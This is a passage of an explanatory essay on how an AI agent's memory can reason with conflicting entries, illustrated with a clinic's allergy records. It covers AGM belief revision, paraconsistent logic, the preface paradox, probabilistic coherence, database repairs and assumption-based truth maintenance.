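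Suppose Ana's form lists allergies to penicillin and latex. The clinic learns that somebody filled in the form as a training exercise, so the agent stops believing even that she is allergic to at least one of them. Then her mother says that Ana is allergic to one of the two, but can't remember which. Under recovery, the agent must again believe that she has both allergies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, about a reader who learns that a book on Cleopatra's children was a novel.

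This happens because contraction that satisfies recovery leaves a conditional for every belief it removes. After the contraction, the agent still believes "if Ana is allergic to penicillin or latex, she is allergic to both". It has no good reason to believe this after discarding the form. But the conditional followed from the form's claims and does not by itself imply an allergy, so contraction keeps it.

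Dropping recovery for belief sets is difficult. One well-studied alternative, severe withdrawal, makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of these beliefs cannot be given up without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes constructing a plausible contraction without recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

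Belief bases avoid the problem because they need not contain the conditional. If the form's two allergies are separate entries, the agent removes both, then adds only what the mother said in her call. A relevance postulate replaces recovery and allows the agent to remove an entry only if that entry helps to imply the claim the agent is giving up.

### Repeated revision

The six postulates cover one change to one belief set, but an agent's memory may change every day. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for sequences of changes. Under the second, if B implies ¬A, then (K ∗ A) ∗ B = K ∗ B. That is, when a later claim contradicts an earlier one, the agent must end up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the earlier claim.

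For Ana's two entries, this requires a rational agent to silently overwrite one with the other, at least in what it believes. It can also destroy undisputed information. Suppose the agent takes in Ana's form as one claim, "allergic to penicillin and latex", and the hospital then reports that she is not allergic to penicillin. The report contradicts the combined claim, so the postulate requires the agent to believe what it would have believed without the form, and the latex allergy is lost too. Entering the two allergies separately avoids this, because the hospital's report does not contradict the claim about latex.

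Researchers disagree about which rules for repeated revision are right. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) proposes an especially conservative operation and shows that, unlike a common alternative, it does not discard older information unnecessarily. But any such rule governs only what the agent believes now, so the agent needs a separate record to find out later what the form listed.

### A graph memory with AGM postulates

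Kumiho, a commercial memory system for AI agents, keeps such a record. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes it as a graph in which each item has a series of numbered versions that nobody can edit. A tag marks the current version. When the hospital record arrives, the system would add a second version to the item for Ana's allergy, link it to the first with an edge labelled "supersedes", and move the tag. The first version stays in the graph, and a log of the tag's movements lets a doctor look up what the agent believed last Tuesday.

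Park treats the contents of all tagged versions as a belief base and offers proofs that revision satisfies every basic postulate except closure, which does not apply to bases. The proofs cover a simple language of ground triples, each with an item, a field and a value, such as "Ana's penicillin allergy; summary; allergic". Park rejects the recovery postulate, so if the agent retracts a claim and later adds it back, other claims from the same old version do not return automatically. A user can still restore that version by moving the tag.

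The simplicity of the language makes consistency easy to prove but creates a conflict with vacuity. Park treats different triples as logically independent, so "allergic" and "not allergic" do not contradict each other as values of the same field. If the new triple contradicts nothing, vacuity requires the agent to keep the old one, but Kumiho drops it from the current view. Fixing this would require a rule that the field can have only one value at a time, and Park lists such rules among the things the logic cannot express.

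The proof of relevance also fails when one version contains several claims. If a version lists both of Ana's allergies, retracting the penicillin allergy removes the latex allergy from the current view too. Park allows builders to store one claim per item, which solves this. Kumiho also retracts only versions that state a claim outright. It would leave the rash and the rule in place, so a model that read both could again conclude that Ana is allergic. When a claim changes, the system can follow recorded dependencies to list the conclusions that need rechecking, but it leaves the decision to the agent.

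In the first of two evaluations of Kumiho, Park ran 49 scenarios that made changes in a fresh graph and checked the result against seven postulates. Some were deliberately awkward, such as revising one item ten times in quick succession or using items named "color" and "colour". All 49 passed. This suggests that the software does what its designer intended, but it does not show that agents give better answers.

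The second used two public tests of conversational memory. On LoCoMo's 1,540 questions about long conversations, Kumiho scored 0.447 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with published scores of about 0.40 for Mem0. Kumiho also declined to answer 97.5% of 446 questions designed to elicit invented answers. On LoCoMo-Plus, a system might have to remember that a speaker gave up sugar when she later mentions desserts. Kumiho got 93.3% of 401 cases right, compared with 45.7% for the best published alternative. When the benchmark's creators repeated the test, Kumiho scored in the mid-80s.

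These results provide little evidence about belief revision. As Park acknowledges, LoCoMo's questions do not require a system to detect contradictions or replace old beliefs. Much of the gain on LoCoMo-Plus seems to come from better indexing, including the use of imagined future situations in which a memory might matter. An earlier version without these additions scored 61.6% on 200 cases.

In a small but more relevant example from Park's own use of the system, the agent stored on 5 February that the user's favourite colour was blue, and on 7 February the user changed it to black. A later search returned both versions, with blue scoring 4.70 and black 3.27. The model had instructions to prefer the newer memory, but the search had already mixed current beliefs with history, and the proofs rely on keeping them separate.

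The AGM postulates restrict only what the agent believes now, so the store can also keep a history of earlier beliefs. If it does, and searches for current beliefs exclude that history, revision can avoid both explosion and silent overwriting.

### Revision inside a four-valued logic

An agent can also combine revision with a logic that tolerates contradictions. As a step towards this, Rodrigues and Russo (1998) translate Belnap's logic into classical logic in *A Translation Method for Belnap Logic*. The translation replaces "Ana is allergic" with two separate statements, one for "told true" and one for "told false". Further axioms reproduce Belnap's truth tables. Rodrigues and Russo prove that the translation preserves Belnap's entailment, so an agent could apply ordinary AGM operations to the translated store.

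In this translation, the form and the hospital record do not conflict, since "told true" and "told false" can hold together. By vacuity, the agent then gives up nothing and simply adds the new report. If we instead apply the Levi identity directly to Belnap's logic, the agent must give up p before accepting "not p", so it discards the form's claim even though keeping it would not cause an explosion. A builder therefore has to choose whether a new report should be added to the old one or replace it.

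In *Realistic Belief Revision*, Restall and Slaney (1995) show that the standard theorems linking postulates to constructions still hold for paraconsistent revision. They also show that an agent can repair an inconsistent belief set gradually, which is impossible in classical logic because all inconsistent belief sets are the same. In FDE, an agent that believes both claims about Ana can give up one of them, keep the clinic's opening time, and leave a dispute about another patient for later. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) credits Rafael Testa and colleagues with a version of AGM for paraconsistent logics, including the logics of formal inconsistency.

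An agent still needs belief revision when conflict no longer forces a change. It has to revise its store when Ana withdraws what she wrote on the form, or when a skin test settles the question and the claim should move from *both* to *false*. In a logic of formal inconsistency, it also has to revise when a report contradicts a certified statement.

Dunn, quoted by Antunes and Rodrigues, thought that incorporating belief revision and defeasible reasoning might be the hardest theoretical problem for paraconsistent logics. Part of the difficulty is deciding when to revise. In AGM, revision is triggered when a conflicting claim arrives. A four-valued store can keep both sides of a dispute indefinitely, so a person or a program has to notice when a decision is needed, for example because a doctor is about to prescribe a drug.

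## The preface paradox and the use of probabilities

AGM requires an agent to give up beliefs until the rest are consistent. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965), published two decades before Makinson helped create AGM, describes an author for whom this seems to be the wrong policy. The author believes every statement in a new book, but also believes, and admits in the preface, that the book contains a mistake somewhere, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems sensible. Makinson wrote that, on the face of it, the author is "being rational though inconsistent".

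### Three hundred claims and one admission

Suppose the clinic's agent stores 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true, with independent errors. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the agent should be about 95% confident that at least one is false. If it accepts whatever is at least 95% likely, it accepts all 300 claims and also the statement that at least one of them is false, which cannot all be true. With a 99% threshold, the same problem arises once the store holds 459 claims.

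The probability that all the claims are true depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If all 300 claims arrived in one file transfer that either worked perfectly or corrupted all of them, each claim could be 99% likely to be true, and so could the whole set. The agent would then have no reason to accept that at least one claim is false. It needs to know where the claims came from to tell whether their errors are independent.

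Any 300 of the 301 entries can be true together. If the admission is removed, the rest are unrelated facts. If one of the claims is removed instead, the remaining claims can all be true, and so can the admission, because the removed claim may be the false one. A program that compared the entries in pairs would make 45,150 comparisons and find no conflict.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that pairwise checks fail in much smaller sets too. Suppose nurses A, B and C each work one of a clinic's two shifts. One note records that A and B work different shifts, another that B and C do, and a third that A and C do. Any two of these notes can be true together, but all three cannot.

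A check of the whole set can reveal the inconsistency, but it doesn't show what to delete. The method of He and colleagues looks for the repair that removes the fewest claims, and here removing any one entry is enough. If the agent deletes the admission, the store becomes consistent but still has a 95% chance of containing an error. Deleting one of the claims is worse. Suppose the agent deletes "Ben has surgery on Tuesday". If the other 299 claims are true and one of the 300 is false, the false one must be the claim about Ben. A classical reasoner would therefore conclude that Ben does not have surgery on Tuesday, although it is 99% likely that he does.

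### What FDE does with the store

FDE avoids explosion here, as it does with Ana's two entries. An assignment that makes the admission at least true must make "all 300 claims are true" at least false, and by the table for "and", it must then make at least one claim at least false. An assignment that fits the store also makes every claim at least true, so it must contain a glut. But any of the 300 claims can be the glut, so in FDE the store does not entail the denial of any particular one.

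FDE blocks explosion, but it still allows the agent, as classical logic does, to join the 300 claims with "and" and conclude that all of them are true. The agent can assert this conclusion as freely as any single claim, even though the small risks of error add up and make the conclusion only 5% likely.

Minimal LP has a further problem. If the claims are basic statements, it keeps 300 models, each with the glut at a different claim. Since every claim is a glut in one of those models, the agent can no longer rely on any of them in a disjunctive syllogism. Adding the single entry that at least one claim is false therefore blocks the inferences that minimal LP was designed to recover.

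### Accepting the inconsistency

The philosophers Peter Klein and Richard Foley would let the agent believe all 301 entries. Ryan (1996) explains in *The Epistemic Virtues of Consistency* that they reject the conjunction principle, under which anyone justified in believing A and in believing B is justified in believing "A and B". The agent can then believe each claim without believing that all of them are true, so it never believes an outright contradiction.

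Henry Kyburg had reached a similar view in 1961 by thinking about lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% likely to lose, but one is certain to win.

Makinson's own answer in 1965 was more cautious. He thought each of the author's beliefs was rational but the collection was not, so the author "must change them", though Makinson did not say how. He later moved closer to Kyburg. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) draws the lesson, among others, that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and looks for criteria for when to keep an inconsistent set. Littlejohn (2024) also argues that rational beliefs need not be consistent.

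Giving up the conjunction principle altogether would severely limit an agent. To warn of a drug interaction, for example, it has to combine "Ana takes warfarin" with "a doctor has prescribed her aspirin". An agent can safely combine a few highly probable claims, because the chance that a conjunction is false is never more than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Two claims that are each 99% likely therefore have at least a 98% chance of both being true, and ten such claims have at least a 90% chance of all being true, whether or not they are independent. Makinson's later paper partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule. An agent could apply this rule by counting the uncertain claims behind each conclusion and stopping when the total risk is too high.

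The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* challenges this position by asking why a contradiction should ever lead people to change their minds if they can rationally hold beliefs that cannot all be true. It suggests that Kyburg might reply that inconsistency is easier to tolerate when it is spread over many statements than when it involves only a few.

Some arithmetic supports that reply. If several claims cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With two claims, at least one has a 50% or greater chance of being false. An inconsistent set must have at least 100 claims before every one of them can be 99% likely to be true. So the preface paradox gives an agent a reason to keep using a large store that it knows is imperfect, but not to believe both entries about Ana's allergy.

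The encyclopedia also describes a case that rejecting conjunction does not solve. A logic student picks 100 answers from a list that contains only logical truths and contradictions. The student believes each answer but, out of modesty, also believes that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, the student believes a contradiction. If none is wrong, the belief that at least one is wrong is itself a contradiction, because it denies a logical truth. An agent that stores mathematical results could end up in the same position, but one that stores only appointments and allergies could not.

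### Withholding belief

Ryan would keep the conjunction principle and deny that a ticket holder is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. On this view, the holder should believe only that it will probably lose. Foley objects that this leads to scepticism. People's evidence that the furniture is still in the room they just left is no better than their evidence that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose, so they would have to give up the belief about the furniture too.

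Ryan replies that the ticket holder has extra evidence, because one ticket is certain to win and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Nobody normally has a comparable reason to expect their furniture to disappear. If a therapist warned a woman that her husband would throw the furniture out of the window on one of the next million days, she would no longer be justified in believing, on any given day, that it would stay. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* covers both the lottery and the preface paradox and concludes that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of claims, but not if they know the set is inconsistent.

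That may be a good account of lotteries, but it would make a store withhold too many true claims. The clinic's agent expects about three of its 300 claims to be false and cannot tell which. If it treated them all as lottery tickets, it could not tell a nurse when Ben's surgery was. Withholding only some claims doesn't help much. The agent would have to cut the store to 68 claims before the remaining ones were more likely than not to be free of error, and about 230 of the 232 it withheld would be true.

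Withholding entries is more useful when some are more likely to be wrong than others. If most of the errors are likely to be in ten entries from an unreliable source, the agent can set those ten aside and use the rest. To do this, it needs a record of how likely each entry is to be true.

### Degrees of confidence and sure loss

An agent with such a record does not have to accept or reject anything outright. It can store a probability of 0.99 for each claim and 0.95 for the admission, and these numbers are compatible. According to the philosopher Joyce, "a central normative doctrine" of the probabilistic approach is that rational degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. Those laws require the agent's confidence in a statement and in its negation to add up to 1.

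The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability is about betting. Suppose an agent is 0.6 confident that Ana is allergic and 0.6 confident that she isn't. If it treats its confidence as a fair price, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she is allergic, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not she is allergic. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can make a Dutch book against an agent exactly when the agent's degrees of confidence fit no probability distribution.

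A clinic's agent does not sell bets, and many philosophers doubt that a guaranteed financial loss shows anything wrong with a belief. Another argument is that degrees of confidence that break the laws of probability are "invariably less accurate than they could be" (Joyce, quoted in Daoust 2020). Suppose the agent has 0.6 confidence that Ana is allergic and 0.6 that she is not. If we measure error by squared distance from the truth, its total error is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 whether or not she is allergic. With 0.5 and 0.5, its error would be 0.50 in either case. This is a better argument for a store, since people consult a store to find out what is true.

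Neither argument refutes Klein and Foley, because someone can believe all 301 entries while holding the compatible degrees of belief 0.99 and 0.95. But the betting argument counts against an agent that treats every accepted entry as certain, because that agent would pay $1 for a ticket on each of the 301 entries and get back at most $300.

An agent can obey the laws of probability and still be wrong. For example, it could be certain that Ana has no penicillin allergy when penicillin would kill her.

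Language models do not reliably give estimates that obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for one or the other. The third figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. Suppose a bettor could trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at prices set by the model's probabilities. Buying tickets on the first two events and selling one on the third would make 3.34 cents whatever the stock did.

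The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.

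Asking GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. An agent can rarely do this, because claims enter its memory one at a time over weeks or months. If it asks a model for a probability each time it stores a claim, the probabilities may contradict each other just as the sentences did.

### Two claims at 0.5

Suppose the agent starts with a confidence of 0.5 that Ana is allergic to penicillin and 0.5 that she is allergic to latex. Based on her intake form, the agent multiplies the odds of a penicillin allergy by nine, which raises its confidence to 0.9. Based on the hospital record, it then divides those odds by nine, which returns its confidence to 0.5. Nobody has reported anything about latex, so the agent's confidence in that allergy is also still 0.5.

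The agent should handle the two claims differently. It can ask Ana about latex. She has already answered the question about penicillin, so the agent should find out why her answer differs from the hospital's. If Ana withdraws what she wrote on the form, the agent's confidence in the penicillin allergy should drop to 0.1. It can work out that figure only if it has kept both reports and the weight it gave to each.

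That record contains both the form's "allergic" and the hospital's "not allergic", but it is not contradictory, because the form does list an allergy and the hospital does deny one. An agent that uses probabilities can therefore avoid believing a contradiction, but it must still store conflicting reports.

Several theories build the difference into the probabilities themselves by starting from Belnap and Dunn's logic. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* gives each statement four numbers that add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the information supports only the statement, only its negation, neither (a gap) or both (a glut). Ana's allergies might then look like this:

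| Allergy | Only for | Only against | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Latex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total support for a statement is the first number plus the last. For both the penicillin allergy and its negation, it is 0.95. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents such a pair as a point in a square with Belnap's four values at its corners. The theory drops the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, but it keeps the rule that the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" have the same sum as the probabilities of A and B. It can also handle the preface paradox, since 300 claims can each have support of 0.99 while their conjunction has support of 0.05.

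In 2010, Dunn proposed a four-valued theory that calculates the numbers for "A and B" directly from those for A and B. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* shows that this makes all statements independent. Learning that Ana had a rash after taking amoxicillin would then never change the agent's confidence that she is allergic to penicillin. The paper's own theory does not assume independence. Childers, Majer and Milne have given a sure-loss argument for non-classical probabilities of this kind, so wanting to avoid a sure loss does not by itself settle which probability laws an agent should follow.

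Like Belnap's four values, though, these numbers leave out who made each report.

### The cost of exact answers

Exact probabilities take many numbers to specify because claims depend on one another. A store with n yes-or-no statements has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and without further assumptions the agent needs a probability for each one. For 300 statements that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the four-valued theory, the count is 4³⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

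If all the claims were independent, 300 numbers would be enough, but some, such as those about a rash and an allergy, plainly are not. A Bayesian network is a compromise that records only direct dependencies, such as the effect of an allergy on the chance of a rash. Calculating exact probabilities is fast when the network is sparse and has few loops. In general, it is as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, which researchers believe is much harder than classical entailment. Large systems therefore usually approximate the probabilities, for instance by sampling combinations at random.

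Somebody also has to supply the numbers, including how much weight to give an intake form relative to a hospital record. A clinic might reasonably do this for Ana's penicillin allergy, because the probability could change what a doctor prescribes. For most other claims, it could keep only the reports, without probabilities.

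## Reasoning from consistent parts of an inconsistent store

A clinic can rarely assign a probability to each entry in its agent's store. Without them, the agent can still keep every entry and use all of classical logic, as long as no single argument draws on entries that conflict. It does this by splitting the store into consistent parts and reasoning within one part at a time.

### Maximal consistent subsets

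Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, let logic alone determine the parts. A maximal consistent subset is a group of entries that can all be true together, and that would become contradictory if the agent added any other entry from the store. Suppose the store has six entries:

1. Ana is allergic to penicillin.
2. Ana is not allergic to penicillin.
3. If Ana is allergic to penicillin, she needs a different antibiotic.
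4. If Ana is allergic to penicillin, she gets a follow-up letter.
5. If Ana is not allergic to penicillin, she gets a follow-up letter.
6. The clinic opens at nine.

Only entries 1 and 2 clash, so there are two maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of them and keeps the other five entries.

| Conclusion | Follows from the part with entry 1? | Follows from the part with entry 2? |
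|---|---|---|
| The clinic opens at nine | yes | yes |
| Ana gets a follow-up letter | yes | yes |
| Ana needs a different antibiotic | yes | no |
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | yes | no |
| Ana is not allergic to penicillin | no | yes |
| The clinic opens at noon | no | no |

A cautious agent accepts only what follows from every part, which here means the opening time and the letter. A bold agent accepts whatever follows from at least one part, so it accepts everything in the table except the last row. Neither agent concludes that the clinic opens at noon, because neither part contains a contradiction.

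The cautious agent reaches the conclusion about the letter, which minimally inconsistent LP did not yield, because each part settles whether Ana has the allergy and a rule applies either way. Disjunctive syllogism also works without restriction on the entries about Ben's rash, since nobody disputes them and they would belong to every part.

Rescher and Manor thought that neither policy captured what we can learn from an inconsistent set of premises. The bold policy allows too many conclusions, since they can contradict each other, and the cautious policy allows too few, as the preface paradox shows. The store with 300 claims and one admission of error has 301 parts, each of which leaves out a different entry. A cautious agent therefore cannot assert any of the 300 claims, including the date of Ben's surgery. The most it can say is that at least 299 of them are true.

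Their remedy was to use only some of the parts, chosen by a preference criterion. Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, study a lexicographic ordering. The agent first compares how many of the most trusted entries each part keeps, and looks at less trusted entries only to break ties. If the clinic ranks hospital tests above intake forms, the agent uses only the part with entry 2 and concludes that Ana is not allergic. AGM revision would give the same answer if the hospital record arrived last, but here the form stays in the store and the ranking can change later.

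Other policies fall between cautious and bold. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses five policies. Under one of them, called "argued" consequence, the agent accepts a conclusion if some part supports it and no part supports its denial. This suits the clinic rather well because the agent issues the warning without taking a position on the allergy. The part with entry 1 implies that Ana needs a different antibiotic, and nothing in the part with entry 2 implies that she doesn't. Argued conclusions never include both a statement and its negation, but three or more of them may still be inconsistent when taken together.

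All of these policies, like repeated revision, depend on how the store divides its entries, so the clinic should again enter the form's two allergies separately.

### Repairs of a database

Database researchers arrived at the cautious policy through a practical problem. Companies that merge data from several sources usually clean it before querying it. According to *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012), cleaning forces arbitrary choices about what to keep. In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) left the data unchanged and redefined what counts as an answer to a query.

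Their approach starts from the rules a database should obey. The most common is a primary key, a column (or group of columns) whose value should identify a single row. The key in this table is the patient's name, so Ana's two rows break the rule.

| Patient (key) | Penicillin allergy | Weight | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | 61 kg | Maple |
| Ana | no | 64 kg | Maple |
| Ben | no | 80 kg | Oak |

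A repair is a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible. For primary keys, that means keeping exactly one row for each key value, so this table has two repairs, one for each of Ana's rows. A consistent answer is an answer that every repair gives. In both repairs Ana is on Maple ward and weighs less than 70 kg, so these are consistent answers, even though the store contains two weights for her. The repairs differ on whether she is allergic to penicillin, so that question has no consistent answer. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* gives a similar example, in which a supplier's rating is either 10 or 15 and is therefore certainly lower than another supplier's rating of 20.

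Checking every repair soon becomes impractical because each patient with two conflicting rows doubles the number of repairs. With 20 such patients, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, repairs.

Often the agent doesn't need to check them. Suppose one table lists each patient's doctor, another lists each doctor's floor, and both contain conflicts. Someone asks whether Ana's doctor works on the second floor. A repair keeps one row for each key, and the choices are independent, so every combination of rows occurs in some repair. The answer is therefore certain to be "yes" exactly when every row for Ana names a doctor who appears in the second table, and every row for each of those doctors gives the second floor. The agent can write that condition as one ordinary SQL query and run it on the inconsistent tables. Conflicts about other patients don't affect the answer.

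The same idea works for longer chains of tables. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) describes a procedure that works backward from the end of the chain. At each table, it removes all the rows for a key value if any of them has no remaining match in the next table. If any rows remain in the first table, every repair gives the answer "yes". The procedure examines each group of rows at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the data.

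Some questions are harder. *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace* (Koutris and Wijsen, 2018) completed a classification of yes-or-no questions about whether rows matching a given pattern exist. It assumes that each table has one primary key and that the question mentions each table at most once. Every such question falls into one of three classes, and a program can determine which.

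| Class | What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | One ordinary SQL query | Does Ana's doctor work on the second floor? |
| L-complete | A query language with recursion; still fast | Is there a patient and a nurse whose records name each other? |
| coNP-complete | Exponential time in the worst case, with any known method | Is there a patient and a nurse whose records give the same room? |

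The question about rooms is hard because the agent's choices affect each other. To show that the answer isn't certain, the agent must find a repair in which no patient shares a room with a nurse. It has to reserve each room for either patients or nurses, so that every patient's rows include a patients' room and every nurse's rows include a nurses' room. Reserving room 4 for patients may leave some nurse with only room 7, and reserving room 7 for nurses may then displace a patient. Once people can have three or more conflicting rows, this is a version of satisfiability, the standard hard problem of logic. The question about Ana's doctor is easier because the agent can look for the worst row under each key without affecting its choices elsewhere.

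Koutris and Wijsen also show that a question is not in the hard class if it links tables only in the usual way, by following a value in one table to the row that has it as a key in another. They say this "goes against a widely spread belief" that the method is impractical.

Their classification assumes that the question stays fixed while the store grows. But an agent may compose a new question each time, and the SQL query that answers it grows with the question. Hannula proves that when the question can vary, the problem is Πp2-complete, even if every question is in the first-order class and every key is a single column. Reasoning in minimally inconsistent LP has the same complexity. For single-column keys, the problem becomes tractable again when a small number of values in the question determine all the others through the keys. In the chain of tables, the first value determines the second,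 the second determines the third, and so on.

Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) built *LinCQA*, a system that rewrites many common questions into SQL that is guaranteed to run in linear time. They tested it on 400 gigabytes of Stack Overflow data, with 551 million rows. In the votes table, 30.9% of the rows shared a key with another row. Even so, four of the five test queries had the same answers in every repair as on the raw data, and the fifth lost only 5 of its 1,250 answers.

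Cautious answering lost more answers on artificial data. With conflicts in 10% of the rows, between 54% and 81% of the answers to the original queries were certain, depending on the query. A query that joins several tables can lose an answer if any of the rows behind it is in dispute.

Which answers the agent loses may also matter more than how many. If a nurse asks for a list of patients with a penicillin allergy, the consistent answers leave out Ana, because she is not allergic in one repair. Treating that list as complete would be dangerous. The bold list includes her. Fan and colleagues suggest returning consistent answers alongside the answers from cleaned data and marking those that are certain. A clinic could likewise show both the consistent list and the bold one.

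Repairs can also take preferences into account, as in the prioritised repairs Wijsen describes, where the database records which of two conflicting rows is preferred. But he observes that most definitions of a repair ignore what the data means, so deleting a row about an allergy counts as the same size of change as deleting a row about a preferred appointment time.

### The same idea for ontologies

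An ontology adds general rules to a collection of facts, for example that every penicillin allergy is a drug allergy, or that nobody can be both allergic to penicillin and tolerant of it. Researchers usually assume that the rules are correct and that any errors are in the facts. A repair is a largest possible set of the stored facts that is consistent with all the rules. The cautious policy, known as AR semantics, is to accept a conclusion only if it follows from each repair when combined with the rules.

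Cautious answering is computationally hard even in DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages designed so that ordinary questions can be turned into database queries. It is coNP-complete in the amount of data. Domenico Lembo and colleagues, who introduced AR semantics in 2010, therefore proposed an approximation called IAR semantics, in which the agent reasons only from the facts that belong to every repair. In DL-Lite it can do this with a database query, because a fact belongs to every repair unless it takes part in some minimal conflict, and a query can search for those conflicts.

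AR semantics accepts everything that IAR semantics accepts, as well as some conclusions that IAR semantics doesn't, such as that Ana gets a follow-up letter. Each repair contains one of the two claims about her allergy, and each claim leads to a letter, so AR semantics accepts that she gets one. IAR semantics removes both claims first, so neither rule about letters applies.

Arieli calls methods that restore consistency before drawing conclusions "conservative", because they treat contradictory data as useless. That describes IAR semantics better than AR semantics, which uses Ana's disputed entries, though only one at a time. IAR semantics still seems a sensible first pass for an agent with a large store. AR semantics would also return every conclusion that IAR semantics does, but it is slower, so the agent can use it only for the few questions where the missing conclusions matter.

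### Labelling conclusions with their assumptions

Cautious answers do not show what a rejected conclusion depended on, but the system de Kleer designed in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) does. Earlier truth maintenance systems, such as Doyle's, marked each statement as believed or not believed and kept the believed ones consistent. To consider different assumptions, they had to work out again which statements to believe. De Kleer's system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. The store as a whole does not have to be consistent.

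Suppose the clinic's agent makes three assumptions: that Ana's intake form is right, that her hospital record is right, and that the clinic's timetable is current. Taking the clinic's rules for granted, it produces these labels:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| Ana is allergic to penicillin | {form} |
| Ana is not allergic to penicillin | {hospital} |
| Ana needs a different antibiotic | {form} |
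| Ana gets a follow-up letter | {form}, {hospital} |
| The clinic opens at nine | {timetable} |

The first two statements contradict each other, so the system records {form, hospital} as a "nogood", a combination that no argument may use. It then deletes any set containing both assumptions from every label. No label here has such a set, so all five statements keep their support. To find out what would be true if the form were right, the agent picks the statements whose labels contain a set made up only of assumptions it is making, and it doesn't have to repeat any reasoning.

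The labels also solve a problem that Belnap's values left open. If Ana phones to withdraw her form, the agent drops that assumption. The allergy and the need for a different antibiotic lose their only support, but the hospital record still supports the letter. An agent that reasons from defaults could use such labels to find the conclusions it has to take back.

If the agent treats each source as one assumption, it can lose conclusions drawn from undisputed facts. Suppose the form also lists a latex allergy, the hospital record gives Ana's blood group as O negative, and the agent concludes that her surgical team needs latex-free gloves and O-negative blood. That conclusion has the label {form, hospital}, which the nogood rules out, so it loses its support. The clinic can avoid this by making each claim a separate assumption, so that the nogood covers only the two claims about penicillin.

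Using smaller assumptions requires more of them, however, and a system with n assumptions has 2ⁿ sets to consider in the worst case. A single label can also grow exponentially. Suppose 20 patients each have an allergy status on the form and another in the hospital record. The statement "every patient has an allergy status on file" needs either of the two sources for each patient, so its label contains 2²⁰ sets, as many as the repairs of 20 conflicting keys. An agent would have to leave such labels incomplete or compute them only when somebody asks.

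De Kleer designed the system for searching through alternatives, where the extra record-keeping can save work. In one puzzle with three yes-or-no choices, trying every combination takes 24 lengthy computations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, but de Kleer shows that eight of these are avoidable because they either repeat earlier results or pursue choices that cannot help.

Contradictions were useful in some of these applications. LOCAL, a program that diagnosed faulty electronic circuits, predicted voltages and currents by assuming that each component was working. When predictions contradicted each other, the assumptions behind them showed which components might be broken. A clinic could use nogoods in a similar way. If the same batch of scanned forms appears in dozens of nogoods, each time in conflict with a different source, the scanner is more likely to be at fault than the other sources.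 Almeida and Casals argue more generally that people building agents now can learn from the algorithms of the 1970s and 1980s, because the designers had to make those algorithms run on real machines.

### Microtheories and fragments

People can also draw the boundaries themselves. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge down in logic, divides its knowledge base into microtheories. Each is a set of claims that share a topic, a source, a period or other background assumptions. The claims within a microtheory are supposed to be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. For example, one about the world of *Dracula* can include the claim that vampires exist, while one about biology includes the claim that they don't. A question has to specify a microtheory, and the system then reasons from that microtheory and the more general ones it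 inherits from.

A clinic could have one microtheory for intake forms and another for hospital records. Both could inherit from a third microtheory about medicine, which states that amoxicillin is a penicillin. This avoids searching for all the maximal consistent subsets. But the system has to rely on its editors, since nothing guarantees that each microtheory is consistent. Contradictions between the two sources also return if somebody creates a microtheory that inherits from both.

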